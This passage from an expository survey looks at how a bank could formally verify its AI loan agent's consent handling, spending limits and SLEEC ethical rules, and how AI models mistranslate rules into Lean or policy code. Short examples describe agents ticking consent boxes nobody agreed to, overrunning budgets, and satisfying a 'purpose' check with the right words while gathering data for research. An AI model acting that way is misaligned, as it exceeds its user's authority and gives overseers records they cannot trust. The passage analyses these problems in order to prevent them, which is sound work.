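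Plans that combine purposes are also a problem for the definition. A man in Philadelphia has a business meeting in New York and a lecture in Washington. He would drive to either one alone, but he has time for both only if he flies. Since he takes each flight only because he has both engagements, each flight serves both purposes under the definition. The conference that invited him to lecture would then apparently have reason to pay for his flight to New York, a result that Tschantz and colleagues recognise as counterintuitive.

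A purpose restriction can also apply to one piece of information within a larger record. Tschantz, Datta and Wing, in *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use*, describe an advertising network that promises not to use visitors' gender for marketing. It has three advertisements:

| Advertisement | Value if the visitor is a woman | Value if the visitor is a man |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 3 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 |
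| 3 | 3 | 9 |

If visitors are equally likely to be women or men, the first and third advertisements each average 6 and the second averages 7, so a network that ignored gender would always show the second. An auditor who sees it show the first to a woman can conclude that it broke its promise. The auditor has to simulate ignorance because the network's reasoning is hidden. A bank can test its own agent more directly by changing the forbidden item in a file and running the agent again.

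Tschantz and colleagues conclude that rules against conflicts of interest are justified because purposes are hard to prove. A hospital can forbid physicians from referring patients to their own practices, even though some of those referrals would be useful. The bank could similarly deny its loan agent any tool that sends data to the marketing department. A program can enforce that rule by checking every tool call, without determining the purpose of any action.

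### When an agent consents for someone

Software can give consent as well as rely on it. Pardo and Le Métayer describe a user, Alice, who likes special offers from a flight-search website but wants her cookies sent only over secure connections. She sets a policy that lets the website use secure cookies for special offers until a certain date. Her browser can then compare the website's options with the policy and choose one automatically.

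A certificate for this kind of consent would need Alice's signed policy and a proof that the chosen option is within it. In Appel and Felten's logic, the browser controls one narrow kind of statement and doesn't speak for Alice in general. If her policy allowed any organisation to use any data for any purpose, every comparison would succeed, but she would have given the blanket permission that the GDPR rules out. Even with a narrow policy, Alice may never see what a particular website plans to do. Her browser has received that information, which is enough for the verified property, but a court might want evidence that she knew it.

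COSMIC's browsing agent clicks buttons such as "Reject All" or "Accept All" to clear cookie banners. When it accepts, the website may record consent although nobody has agreed to anything. This does little harm in a research project, but an applicant's AI assistant might do the same with real data. If the applicant asks it to get a loan by Friday and the form requires consent to marketing, the assistant may well tick the box. The bank's record would then look the same as if the applicant had decided to consent.

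The bank could ask whether a person or a program is completing the form, and require a program to supply a signed policy that covers each box it ticks. The applicant also needs a way to undo what the assistant did. An assistant that can agree to fifty requests in a minute should keep a list of them, because otherwise withdrawing consent would be much harder than giving it.

### Withdrawal after training

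Suppose an applicant agreed on day 10 that the bank could train its credit model on their payment record. The bank trained the model on day 15, and the applicant withdrew consent on day 20. The training was lawful when it happened. Whether the bank may keep using the model depends on what counts as a use of the data. If only reading the record counts, the bank complies as long as nobody reads it again. If running a model trained on the record also counts, every decision the model makes after day 20 is a violation. The temporal definition works with either meaning, so the bank or a regulator has to choose one.

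The stricter meaning would be expensive to follow. Biega and Finck (2021), in *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems*, found no practical way to remove personal data from a trained model without considerable economic and environmental costs. A compromise would give the bank a fixed period, such as 30 days, to replace the model. For every record d and every day t,

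t > w_d + 30 ⟹ d ∉ D_t

where w_d is the day the person withdrew consent for d, and D_t is the dataset behind the model in use on day t. With decision trees, the bank could meet this deadline by retraining and proving the new run. For a neural network, the proof alone might take longer than 30 days.

The bank must also have asked for the right consent. In Robol and colleagues' framework, an existing consent covers a new purpose only if the new purpose is part of the old one. The bank could list "improving our models" under "assessing loans", and a proof would then show that everyone who applied for a loan had agreed to the training. A separate, unticked box for training would avoid this, and the text beside it could explain how long withdrawing consent takes to affect the model.

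## Proving limits on resource use

The spending limit is the easiest of the bank's four conditions to prove. No record can fully establish that an applicant agreed freely, but a program can count euros. The cost of a loan decision is the sum of the costs of its steps, so a proof needs only addition and a comparison with the limit. The hard part is knowing which numbers to add, especially when the limit is on energy or water instead of money.

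### Memory bounds for downloaded programs

Proofs of this kind began with programs downloaded onto phones and smart cards, which had little memory. The usual safeguard was to watch a program and stop it once it exceeded its limit, which wasted the resources it had already used. In *Mobile Resource Guarantees for Smart Devices*, Aspinall, Gilmore and colleagues (2005) extended proof-carrying code so that a program arrives with a proof of how much memory it needs.

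One example is a program that sorts a list of n numbers. The list takes up n memory cells and the sorted copy another n, so the bound is s(n) = 2n. Software works out this bound from the program's source code. The device sets aside 2n cells before the program starts, so the program never has to ask for more. *Resource Guarantees* (Stark, 2006) also describes bounds on running time.

An agent built on a language model has no such formula, because nobody can tell from a loan application how many searches or attempts the agent will make. The bank therefore has to enforce its limit at each step.

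### Spending so far plus the worst case

Ciliberto and colleagues give a rule for a step q under a budget B:

spent + κ(q) ≤ B

Here κ(q) is the most that the step can cost, including any charges while the agent waits for a reply or after the step fails. Suppose the bank allows 5 euros per application and the agent has spent 3.20. Its next step is to buy a second credit file, which usually costs 1.50 euros but costs 1.90 if the bureau has to search its archive. The usual price would bring the total to 4.70, but the worst case would bring it to 5.10, so the agent can't prove that the step stays within the limit. If every step passes this test, the total never exceeds 5 euros.

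Charges can also arrive after a step has finished. Ciliberto and colleagues' payment tool therefore records the maximum amount in a ledger before it sends a payment instruction, and never lowers or removes the entry. For each instruction j,

aⱼ ≤ uⱼ ≤ rⱼ

where aⱼ is the amount charged, uⱼ the limit given to the payment provider and rⱼ the amount in the ledger. Adding up all the instructions shows that total charges can't exceed the ledger's total, which the contract keeps within B. The first inequality relies on the provider to respect its limits, and the second on the tool to record each payment before sending it.

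κ is harder to find for the language model itself, because providers charge by the token and report the total only after a call ends. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, collected 63 confirmed incidents in which AI agents overran their budgets, including one that cost a user about 2,150 dollars. Khan's software reserves an estimated maximum before each call. The default estimate is four to six times the actual cost, so near the limit the software would refuse many calls the agent could afford. The estimate also fails for models that reason before they answer, because providers charge for hidden reasoning tokens that the cap on the answer's length doesn't cover. Even when the estimate holds, the software limits only the spending the provider reports.

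### Dividing a budget among sub-agents

An agent may pass parts of its work to other agents. If it keeps an amount c for itself and gives its sub-agents budgets B₁ to Bₖ, the conservation rule is

c + B₁ + … + Bₖ ≤ B

The loan agent could keep 1 of its 5 euros, give 2 to a sub-agent that checks income, and give 2 to another that checks identity. If the amounts each sub-agent keeps and gives out also add up to no more than its own budget, total spending stays within 5 euros however many levels of sub-agents there are. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves this for six kinds of resource at once, and its program checks the division before any model runs.

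The sub-agents' limits must add up to no more than the parent's. If the parent has 5 euros and gives two sub-agents limits of 3 euros each, both limits are below 5, but together the sub-agents can spend 6. The limits also have to be non-negative. An early version of *Concordat* (2026), a programming tool for AI agents, accepted negative budgets, so an agent with 5 euros could give a sub-agent −3 and have 8 left for itself.

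A budget can fail even when it is divided correctly. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example that also applies to the bank. Suppose the loan agent has 4 euros for checks that cost 2 euros each, and divides the money between sub-agents A and B.

| Event | A can spend | B can spend | Charged so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent divides the budget | 2 | 2 | 0 |
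| B buys a check | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| A orders a check, but the reply gets lost | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| The agent assumes A's order failed and gives the 2 euros to B | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| B buys another check | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| A's order goes through late | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Each step looks safe to the agent that takes it, but the bank pays 6 euros. The mistake was to treat a missing reply as evidence that nothing had happened. In Zhu and Wang's protocol, the money for an order stays reserved until authenticated evidence shows whether the order went through. If that evidence never arrives, the system writes the money off. At every moment,

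available + in transit + reserved + uncertain + spent + written off = issued

B then can't buy the second check while A's order is uncertain, even if that order failed, so the applicant may have to wait. The guarantee also requires every paid order to pass through a gateway that follows the protocol.

Ordinary programming errors can have the same effect. Eleven entries in Khan's catalogue involve agents that passed work to several sub-agents at once. Khan reproduced the error by having sub-agents share a budget with no protection against simultaneous use, and spending exceeded the limit in all 30 runs. Three correctly written versions never exceeded it. In one, the programming language rejects any program that copies a budget or uses it again after giving it away.

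### Agent Contracts

Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, combine resource limits with the other terms of a task. They were responding to cases like that of a research system in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days, at a cost of 47,000 dollars. Their contract has seven parts:

C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ)

For the loan agent, the input I would be the application and credit file, the output O a decision with reasons, S the tools it may use, R its limits on money and tokens, and T the time allowed. Φ contains the tests for success, and Ψ the events that end the contract, such as the applicant withdrawing the application. After each action, a monitor adds up what the agent has used and stops the agent when it reaches a limit.

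Ye and Tan ran four experiments:

| Task | What they compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 70 programming problems | A limit of 50,000 tokens and 3 rounds of revision, against no token limit and 6 rounds | 90% fewer tokens and 525-fold lower variance with the contract |
| 50 research topics | A budget divided among three agents, against no limits | No division exceeded the total budget |
| 50 logic puzzles | Contracts allowing 30, 60 or 90 seconds, with more reasoning at each level | 70%, 76% and 86% solved |
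| 24 crisis messages | A quality threshold and a limit on rounds, against no contract | 23% fewer tokens, with similar quality |

The 90% reduction is from an average of 34,606 tokens per problem to 3,461. With an average that low and so little variation, none of the 70 runs under contract can have reached 50,000 tokens, so the token limit never stopped an agent. The savings must have come from the lower limit on rounds and from messages telling the agent how much of its budget remained, which the other group didn't get. The agents under contract also solved fewer problems, 52.9% compared with 60.0%. That difference isn't statistically significant, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss.

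The absence of conservation violations concerns only how the system divided the budget. One agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens still used 56,000 before the monitor stopped it. Ye and Tan acknowledge that their method can't prevent a single large call from exceeding the budget. The worst-case rule would have blocked the call that took the agent over its limit, if someone had known the maximum number of tokens the call could use.

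### Keeping enough in reserve to stop

Some costs continue until somebody stops them. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a company whose agent runs jobs on rented cloud computers, which go on charging while they shut down. The contract requires that

b + rh ≤ B and t + h ≤ d

where b is the bill so far, r the highest rate at which the jobs can charge, h the longest time that shutting them down can take, t the current time and d the deadline. The product rh is the money set aside for shutting down.

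Suppose the bank's agent has 100 euros to retrain the credit model. The bill is 70 euros, the jobs cost up to 2 euros a minute, and shutting them down takes up to 5 minutes. The contract holds because 70 + 2 × 5 = 80. The Airlock can leave the jobs running for another p minutes if

70 + 2(p + 5) ≤ 100

so it has to act within 10 minutes. If the agent asks to start more jobs and raise the rate to 7 euros a minute, the sum becomes 70 + 7 × 5 = 105 and the request has no valid proof. A rule that looked only at the bill would have allowed it, since 70 is well below 100.

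The shutdown also satisfies the contract. After u minutes of shutting down, the bill has risen by at most ru and the reserve still needed has fallen by ru, so their sum hasn't increased. But the proof depends on the figure for h being correct. If shutting down actually took 8 minutes, a shutdown that began with the bill at 90 euros could end with it at 106.

### Measuring energy, water and emissions

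The same rules work for energy, with watt-hours in place of euros. However, a credit bureau publishes its prices, while few providers publish how much energy a model call uses, so somebody has to measure it, and the measurement becomes a premise of the proof.

*Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) reports measurements for Gemini, Google's AI assistant. *The Compression Paradox in LLM Inference* (2026) quotes Google's median figures for a text prompt as 0.24 watt-hours and 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent. Ten median prompts for a loan would use 2.4 watt-hours, but the bank can't use the median as κ, because half of all prompts use at least that much. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) points out that energy use varies substantially with the model, task, hardware and deployment, and calls for task-specific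 figures that outsiders can verify.

An attestation from a meter would stop a provider from changing a reading later. But a server handles requests from many customers at once, so somebody still has to decide how much of the reading to attribute to the bank. The meter also has to be accurate and connected to all the relevant equipment.

The result also depends on what the bank counts. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026) lists figures that providers should disclose, with sample values of 0.48 watt-hours per 1,000 tokens and 0.12 litres of water per kilowatt-hour. The water figure covers only what the data centre uses on site. If a loan decision takes 50,000 tokens, it uses 24 watt-hours of electricity and about 3 millilitres of water on site. If generating the electricity takes another 2 litres per kilowatt-hour, the total is about 51 millilitres. The decision would then meet a limit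 of 10 millilitres only if the bank leaves out the water used to generate electricity. Similarly, Google's emissions figures take account of the renewable energy it buys, so a limit in grams has to specify whether such purchases count.

Current disclosures are too limited for most proofs of this kind:

- **Models:** *The Compression Paradox in LLM Inference* reported in March 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had published no sustainability reports or detailed emissions data. According to *Accounting for AI Inference in Corporate GHG Inventories* (2026), the providers that do publish figures give them per prompt or per account, in a form that nobody else can apply to another model or region.
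- **Data centres:** Most large technology companies disclose only the water they use directly on site, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised by Kitson (2026), in *AI infrastructure consumes far more water than tech companies report*.
- **Legal duties:** The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document their known or estimated energy consumption, so an estimate is enough.

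In June 2026 the United Nations called on AI companies to disclose the full environmental impact of their data centres, The Straits Times reported in *UN chief calls on AI firms to come clean on environmental costs* (2026). For now, the bank could prove a limit on tokens but would usually have to rely on someone else's estimate to convert that limit into energy.

### Waste and unfairness within the limit

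An agent can keep to a 5-euro limit and still spend 4.90 euros on checks that could never change its decision. It can also refuse an applicant after a single cheap check when another would have shown that the applicant could repay. A low limit can be unfair too. Five euros may cover the checks for someone with one salary but not for someone with irregular income from several jobs, whose application needs more of them. In Ye and Tan's puzzles, the agents with the tightest limits solved the fewest.

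A limit on each decision also doesn't limit the total. If a bank started reassessing a million customers every night at 24 watt-hours each, it would use 24 megawatt-hours a night without breaking the limit. The bank could set an overall budget and use the conservation rule to divide it, but no such budget covers all data centre users. *Accounting for AI Inference in Corporate GHG Inventories* cites a forecast by the International Energy Agency that data centres' electricity use will roughly double, from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030.

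Using water and energy can also harm people who have no part in the contract. A litre of water matters more in a town with a drought than in a rainy one, and a data centre that burns gas on site pollutes its neighbours' air. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that an agreement may serve its parties while harming others. The bank could give extra weight to water from dry regions, and a checker could add up the weighted litres. But somebody would have to choose the weights, and the town's residents might reject any that the bank and its provider agreed on without them.

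## Turning ethical principles into precise rules

Residents who reject the bank's weights for water accept the arithmetic but object to a choice that somebody made before any proof began. People make similar choices whenever they turn a principle such as "respect the applicant's privacy" into a condition that a machine can check. They may measure the wrong thing, forget an exception, write two rules that conflict, or translate a good English rule into a formula that means something else.

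### From a principle to a rule

One method for doing this produces SLEEC rules, named after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms they express. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, divide the work into five stages:

1. List what the agent can perceive and do.
2. Draw up rules with the people concerned, including users, lawyers, ethicists and regulators.
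3. Check the rules for conflicts and gaps.
4. Build the rules into the agent.
5. Verify that the agent obeys them.

If the team finds a problem at any stage, it returns to an earlier stage or ends the project. Calinescu and colleagues consider cancellation a good outcome if the alternative is an agent that violates people's norms.

Their example is a home-help robot from a research project called ALMI, for people with mild cognitive and physical impairments. The robot can detect that somebody is lying on the floor and can call emergency support. Respect for autonomy suggests that the person should decide whether it calls, but a robot can't perceive autonomy. The second stage therefore looks for a proxy, something the robot can detect that stands in for the principle. Here the proxy is whether the user assents to the call, which the robot can find out by asking. With the names shortened, the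 resulting rule is:

when Fall then CallHelp within 4 minutes
unless (not Assent) then not CallHelp within 4 minutes

A SLEEC rule has a trigger, a response, usually a deadline, and any number of "unless" clauses. The bank could write "when an application arrives then read the credit file, unless the register shows no consent, then refer the case to a loan officer". The bank would then be using the register entry as a proxy for the applicant's agreement.

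### The meaning of "unless"

A program can't apply a rule containing "unless" until that word has an exact meaning. In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024) work out this meaning for a nursing-home robot. The robot should open the curtains when the user asks, unless the user is undressed. In that case it should refuse and explain why, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it should open them.

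"Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" seems to imply that she stays away if she is in Rome. But a speaker could add "and if she is in Rome, she may join remotely" without contradiction. The sentence therefore means only that she attends if she isn't in Rome. In general, "φ unless ψ" means ¬ψ ⟹ φ, and "φ unless ψ, in which case χ" means

(¬ψ ⟹ φ) ∧ (ψ ⟹ χ)

Let a mean that the user asks, d that the user is dressed and h that the user is highly distressed. The curtain rule becomes

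(a ∧ d ⟹ open) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ ¬h ⟹ refuse ∧ explain) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ h ⟹ open)

where "open", "refuse" and "explain" are obligations. Troquard and colleagues also had to separate two senses of "tells", because the user tells the robot to do something and the robot tells the user a fact.

Formal languages can still differ in how they treat a chain of exceptions. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone et al., 2026) gives an example of such a chain in a rule for a robot that leads exercise sessions. When the patient stops exercising, the robot shows the next exercise after a minute. If the patient did too few repetitions, it encourages them instead. If it has already encouraged them, it asks how they want to continue. If the exercises have caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

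In the semantics that De Sanctis and colleagues use, an exception counts only if all the earlier ones also apply. A patient who completed every repetition but got hurt would therefore be shown the next exercise. In the language that Calinescu and colleagues use, a single true exception overrides the default response, so the same rule would not show that patient the next exercise. De Sanctis and colleagues chose their order to avoid needless interruptions, and they leave severe physical problems to the robot's main program. But a nurse who read only the English rule could reasonably expect an alert.

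### Conflicts and gaps

Once the rules have a formal meaning, software can search them for four kinds of flaw:

| Flaw | Meaning | Possible example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | In some situation, the agent can't obey both rules | "Decide within a day" and "never decide while consent is in doubt" |
| Redundancy | Obeying one rule always means obeying another | Limits of 5 and 6 euros on the same spending |
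| Insufficiency | The rules allow conduct that people wanted to prevent | Nothing stops the agent from reading a spouse's file |
| Over-restrictiveness | The rules block something the system exists to do | Nobody without a credit history can get a decision |

One tool described by Calinescu and colleagues compares rules in pairs to find conflicts and redundancies. Another translates the whole set of rules into logic and can find all four flaws, but only if people first list the conduct to prevent and the functions to preserve.

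The ALMI robot has a second emergency rule, which requires it to call for help within 2 minutes of a smoke alarm. Suppose the user falls and refuses help, and the alarm goes off a minute later. The smoke rule requires a call by minute 3, while the fall rule forbids any call until minute 4, so the robot must break one of them. If the fall rule bans calls for b minutes and the alarm sounds s minutes after the fall, the rules conflict when

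s + 2 ≤ b

Since s can be zero, any ban of 2 minutes or more can cause a conflict. (Calinescu and colleagues give the ban as 4 minutes in their table and 3 in their text, but both are long enough.) They remove the conflict by shortening the ban to 1 minute, but the robot then has to respect a user's refusal for only a minute, even when there is no fire. Making an exception for smoke alarms would have preserved more of the user's autonomy. People still have to decide which value to prioritize when the tool finds a conflict.

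The second tool found that the robot could never call help for an unconscious person. Somebody who can't answer doesn't assent, so "not Assent" is true and the ban applies. The rule was meant to respect a refusal, but it also applies when the person is silent. The corrected rule applies the ban only if the user is responsive, so the robot also needs a way to check for a response. The mistake is easy to repeat. Calinescu and colleagues later write that the safeguard for the corrected rule prevents a call unless the user assents or a higher-priority trigger, such as a smoke alarm, applies. A programmer who worked from that description would again leave an unconscious person without help.

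Once the rules are settled, a model checker can check a design against them. In one candidate design, the robot prioritized fetching ingredients for a meal. The checker found a run in which 5 minutes passed between a fall and the call, one more than the rule allows.

### Enforcing the rules while a robot works

De Sanctis and colleagues built software that applies SLEEC rules while a robot is working. It reads the robot's sensors, works out which conditions hold, and sends the robot any resulting obligations, which override its planned tasks. One of the nine rules in their rehabilitation scenario requires the robot to share a patient's medical data on request, unless the patient hasn't consented or the person asking isn't authorised, in which case the robot must explain why it can't.

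They tested the software in 750 simulated situations with randomly chosen conditions, and it produced the expected obligation every time. Each result took 76 milliseconds on average, of which evaluating the rules took less than 2. In larger tests, evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, but it was still only around 15 milliseconds for a rule set about as large as the largest they found in the literature.

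The perfect score is evidence that the system applies its rules correctly (verification), but not that the rules are good (validation), because the expected answers came from the rules themselves. The simulation also directly supplied conditions such as whether a patient was in pain, so the tests didn't measure how often a real robot would misjudge them. The prototype on a humanoid robot doesn't yet enforce time limits.

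To validate the rules, De Sanctis and colleagues interviewed four academics who had published on SLEEC, but no patients or nurses. The interviews led to several changes, such as having the robot ask permission to keep the door open if the patient wants privacy but the room is too warm. The experts disagreed about whether the consent rule protects patients' autonomy or just reflects a legal requirement.

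### Conditions that hold by degree

Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, argue that conditions such as "dressed" and "highly distressed" can be partly true. They use fuzzy logic, which gives a statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1. They also replace "unless" with "if", "else if" and "else", because they consider Troquard and colleagues' reading of "unless" inconsistent.

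For clothing, the user gives each type of garment a value and sets a threshold. If a T-shirt counts for 0.4, trousers for 0.5 and the threshold is 0.8, somebody wearing both is dressed and somebody wearing only the T-shirt isn't. For distress, the robot takes the user's age, blood pressure, heart rate and temperature, and compares them with rules for low, medium and high distress. These levels have the values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. If Dᵢ is the value for rule i and wᵢ is how well the readings fit that rule, the overall score is

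D = Σ wᵢDᵢ / Σ wᵢ

In the worked example, D is 0.635, which is above the 0.6 threshold for "highly distressed", so the robot opens the curtains even though the user is undressed.

Assadi and Inverardi take a score of 0.635 to mean that high distress dominates. But their formula gives the same score to readings that fit "medium" at 0.55 and "high" at 0.45, since 0.55 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.635. Readings that fit "medium" twice as well as "high" already reach the threshold. Exercise or a fever could also raise the score without any distress. The method makes these choices visible, but Assadi and Inverardi illustrate it with only one case and report no trial with users. If the bank graded explanations for missed payments this way, someone would still have to choose the cut-off.

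### Duties and permissions in the EU AI Act

Laws contain many kinds of statement that a simple "when, then, unless" rule doesn't capture. Lawniczak (2025), in *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*, found at least these in the EU's main law on AI:

| Wording or provision | What a formal version has to represent |
|---|---|
| "Shall" and "shall not" | Obligations and prohibitions |
| "May" and "is empowered to" | Permissions |
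| Corrective action when a system doesn't comply | A duty that arises when someone breaches another duty |
| Separate duties for providers and importers | Who has each duty |
| "Consider or have reason to consider" | A belief, which may be false |
| "Before placing" a system on the market | The order of events |
| "Unless and in so far as" | Exceptions |
| "Strictly necessary" | Conditions that hold by degree |

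Under Article 20 of the EU AI Act, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system does not comply with the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. A formal version of this single sentence must represent the provider's belief, the breach, the provider's duty to act and the time limit.

Logics exist for each of these, but combining them is hard. Lawniczak formalised sample articles in LogiKEy, a framework for comparing logics. Prohibitions and duties after a breach worked well in a deontic logic with conditional obligations. Duties of particular agents were harder to formalise. One logic covers both actions and duties, but the software couldn't find any situation in which all its axioms held. Two simpler alternatives worked only with one or two possible worlds. Lawniczak has not yet tested beliefs, time, exceptions or degrees.

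Even where the automated reasoning worked, the formula didn't always match the law. Article 5 prohibits certain manipulative systems that cause, or are "reasonably likely to cause", significant harm. The formal version replaces this with a single condition, that the system "has or may have" a harmful consequence, so a remote chance of slight harm is enough. The formal ban on social scoring applies only to systems used by or for public authorities, a limit that isn't in the text quoted beside it. A private bank that scored applicants on their social lives could violate the quoted text and still comply with the formula.

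### Why a proof checker misses a mistranslation

People wrote Lawniczak's formulas, but AI models increasingly translate ordinary language into such formulas, which is known as autoformalisation. A proof checker compares a proof only with the formal statement, so it can't detect errors in the translation.

*Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a small example in which a user asked ChatGPT for a Lean version of a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The claim is true because the expression equals (x − 1)²(x + 1), but the user's proof used (x − 1)(x + 1)². ChatGPT returned a valid proof with the correct factors. Lean accepted that proof, which established the claim, but the user's written argument was still wrong. Similarly, the bank's agent could supply a valid proof that its rules require a refusal, along with a letter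 that gives the applicant a different and mistaken reason.

The same thing can happen in major projects. In 2026 OpenAI published a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down, both as a paper and in Lean. Bastounis and colleagues found intermediate results that differ between the two, though they don't claim that the paper's argument is wrong. For example, one estimate in the paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean result requires five and is therefore weaker. The Lean proof establishes the theorem but doesn't confirm every step in the paper.

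### How often AI models mistranslate

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI translations of mathematics into Lean change the meaning. The researchers had AI systems translate 227 statements from four university mathematics textbooks, without proofs. A translation counted as faithful if it compiled, meaning Lean accepted it as well formed, and if two AI judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for matching the original.

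An agent built on GPT-5.2 produced translations that compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but the judges accepted only 57.7%. Three people then reviewed all 67 translations that compiled but were rejected, and at least two of the three found 54 of those translations wrong. Real errors therefore account for at least 23.8 percentage points of the 29.5-point gap.

One error involved a set of matrices that contains the product of any two of its members and the inverse of each. The textbook says that such a set contains the identity matrix. But Lean's mathematical library defines the "inverse" of a matrix that has none as the zero matrix. A set containing only the zero matrix then meets the conditions but doesn't contain the identity, so the Lean statement is false. A bank would make a similar mistake if its database stored missing incomes as 0 and a lending rule treated those applicants as having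 no income.

Lean's error messages helped the agent write valid code more than they helped it preserve meaning. On average, access to them raised the share of translations that compiled by 49.3 percentage points, but translations that the judges rejected accounted for 22.1 of those points. An agent that keeps changing a statement until Lean accepts it can lose the original meaning.

Newer models do much better. With one attempt at each statement and no tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced translations that compiled 94.3% and 96.0% of the time, respectively. GPT-5.2, this time the only judge, accepted 83.3% of each model's translations and rejected 54 in total. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed those 54 and classified only 4 as translation errors. In most of the other cases, the judge had misread a faithful translation, and in some the textbook statement itself was defective.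 The true number of errors may be higher, because nobody reviewed the accepted translations and the reviewing models had missed about one error in six in an earlier test. The newer models may also have seen the textbooks in training. Still, the agent's 57.7% doesn't represent the best current systems.

As translators improve, a judge's rejections become less informative. Suppose a share e of the translations are wrong, and the judge accepts a share m of the wrong ones and rejects a share f of the right ones. The share of rejections that are real errors is

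e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f)

If m and f are both 10% and 30% of the translations are wrong, 79% of the rejected translations are actually wrong. If only 1% of the translations are wrong, that share falls to 8%. Bank staff who checked each rejection would then nearly always find no error, and they might stop checking carefully.

### Errors in specifications written by people

Specifications written by people can be just as unreliable. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) audited CLEVER, a collection of 161 small programming problems, each with a Lean specification written by a person. Three AI agents, based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, wrote their own specifications from the English descriptions and tried to prove them equivalent to the originals. The audit found that 80 of the 161 original specifications were arguably wrong, and CLEVER's creators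 accepted every finding. The agents judged Claude's specifications defensible for 159 of the problems, an assessment that Sosso and colleagues inspected.

In 15 problems, the author had written "P and Q" instead of "if P then Q". If the bank made this mistake with the rule "if the applicant has withdrawn consent, the agent stops", it would require every applicant to have withdrawn consent. In another 12, Lean grouped the parts of a formula differently from what the author intended. Another 13 original specifications were sound, but the English also allowed other readings, and the agents had chosen one of those.

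The agents also wrote programs and tried to prove that they met the original specifications, but this exposed only about half of the flawed specifications. Claude proved programs correct against 34 flawed specifications, and such proofs were more common when the flaw made the specification too weak. Because a weak rule is easy to satisfy, the bank could collect valid proofs for years without noticing the problem.

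### Translating an agent's instructions into policy code

Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, worked with instructions closer to ethical rules. They used Gemini 3 Pro to translate a policy for an agent that handles medical records into Cedar, Amazon's language for access rules. A conventional program checked each draft for invalid code, contradictions and rules with no effect. Another AI model compared the draft with the English policy, and Gemini revised the draft. The policy had 88 rules, 23 of which another team had already coded by hand.

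Mondl and colleagues then replayed recordings of the agent's work through the new rules. With the hand-coded safeguards in place, no recorded run had broken any of the 23 rules. The new rules would have blocked 167 of 300 ordinary runs and 42 of 49 runs in which a user had tried to make the agent break the policy. This suggests the translation covers more of the policy, although some of the new rules came from the other team's software.

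The test measured coverage, not whether the agent would remain useful. The new rules blocked 85 of the 86 ordinary runs that tried to change a record. The two rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before a change. A live agent might respond to a block by asking for confirmation, but a recorded run can't change, so the number of tasks a live agent would complete is unknown.

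The formal rules capture only part of the policy. Four of its eight sections, including those on clinical reasoning and on how the agent presents itself, have no formal rules because checking compliance would require judging what the agent writes. The instruction to use patients' data only for their care became a check that a field called "purpose" contains the words "patient care", so an agent that gathers data for research passes if it enters those words.

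### From mathematics to ethical rules

The basic problem in formalizing both mathematics and ethics is that a checker may accept code that does not express what its author meant. Hidden conventions, such as assigning an inverse to a matrix that has none, can mislead a bank as easily as a mathematician. An agent that revises a lending rule until the code compiles can also change the rule's meaning.

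The newest models' low error counts don't carry over easily to ethical principles. Lean's library already defines most of the terms in a university mathematics textbook, and specialists largely agree on what they mean. It has no definition of "dignity" or "a reasonable explanation", so a translator has to invent one, and reviewers may disagree about it for good reasons. Ambiguity is a serious obstacle even in mathematics. Bastounis and colleagues prove that resolving it is, in general, harder than determining whether a program will ever stop (the halting problem), which no algorithm can do for all programs.

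If a theorem is false once translated into formal language, attempts to prove it fail, and somebody may look for the reason. Ethical rules often lack this warning, because a rule that allows too much permits harmful actions without causing any proof to fail.

### Checking that a rule means what people want

The easiest check is to run the formula on cases whose verdicts the bank's staff agreed on before they saw the formula. A program can also generate thousands of cases. Such tests take little effort but can miss many errors. When an earlier team used generated cases to test CLEVER's specifications, it flagged 18 as defective, whereas Sosso and colleagues found 80.

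A solver can search for counterexamples instead. The bank might ask whether the rules ever let the agent read a file after the applicant has withdrawn consent. A search like this revealed the problem with the unconscious user, but it depends on somebody thinking of the right question.

In back-translation, a person or model that hasn't seen the original turns the formula back into English. The fairness formula that Priya T.V. and Rao used would become "every applicant ought to be a woman whom the bank refuses", and any loan officer would notice the mistake. There is less evidence for this method. Zhang and colleagues mention it but test a related one, in which two AI judges compare the English directly with the Lean. The judges' verdicts matched those of most human reviewers in 54 of 59 cases, and the reviewers confirmed 44 of the 46 translations that the judges had accepted. A back-translator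 could also hide an error by correcting it, much as ChatGPT did with the faulty proof.

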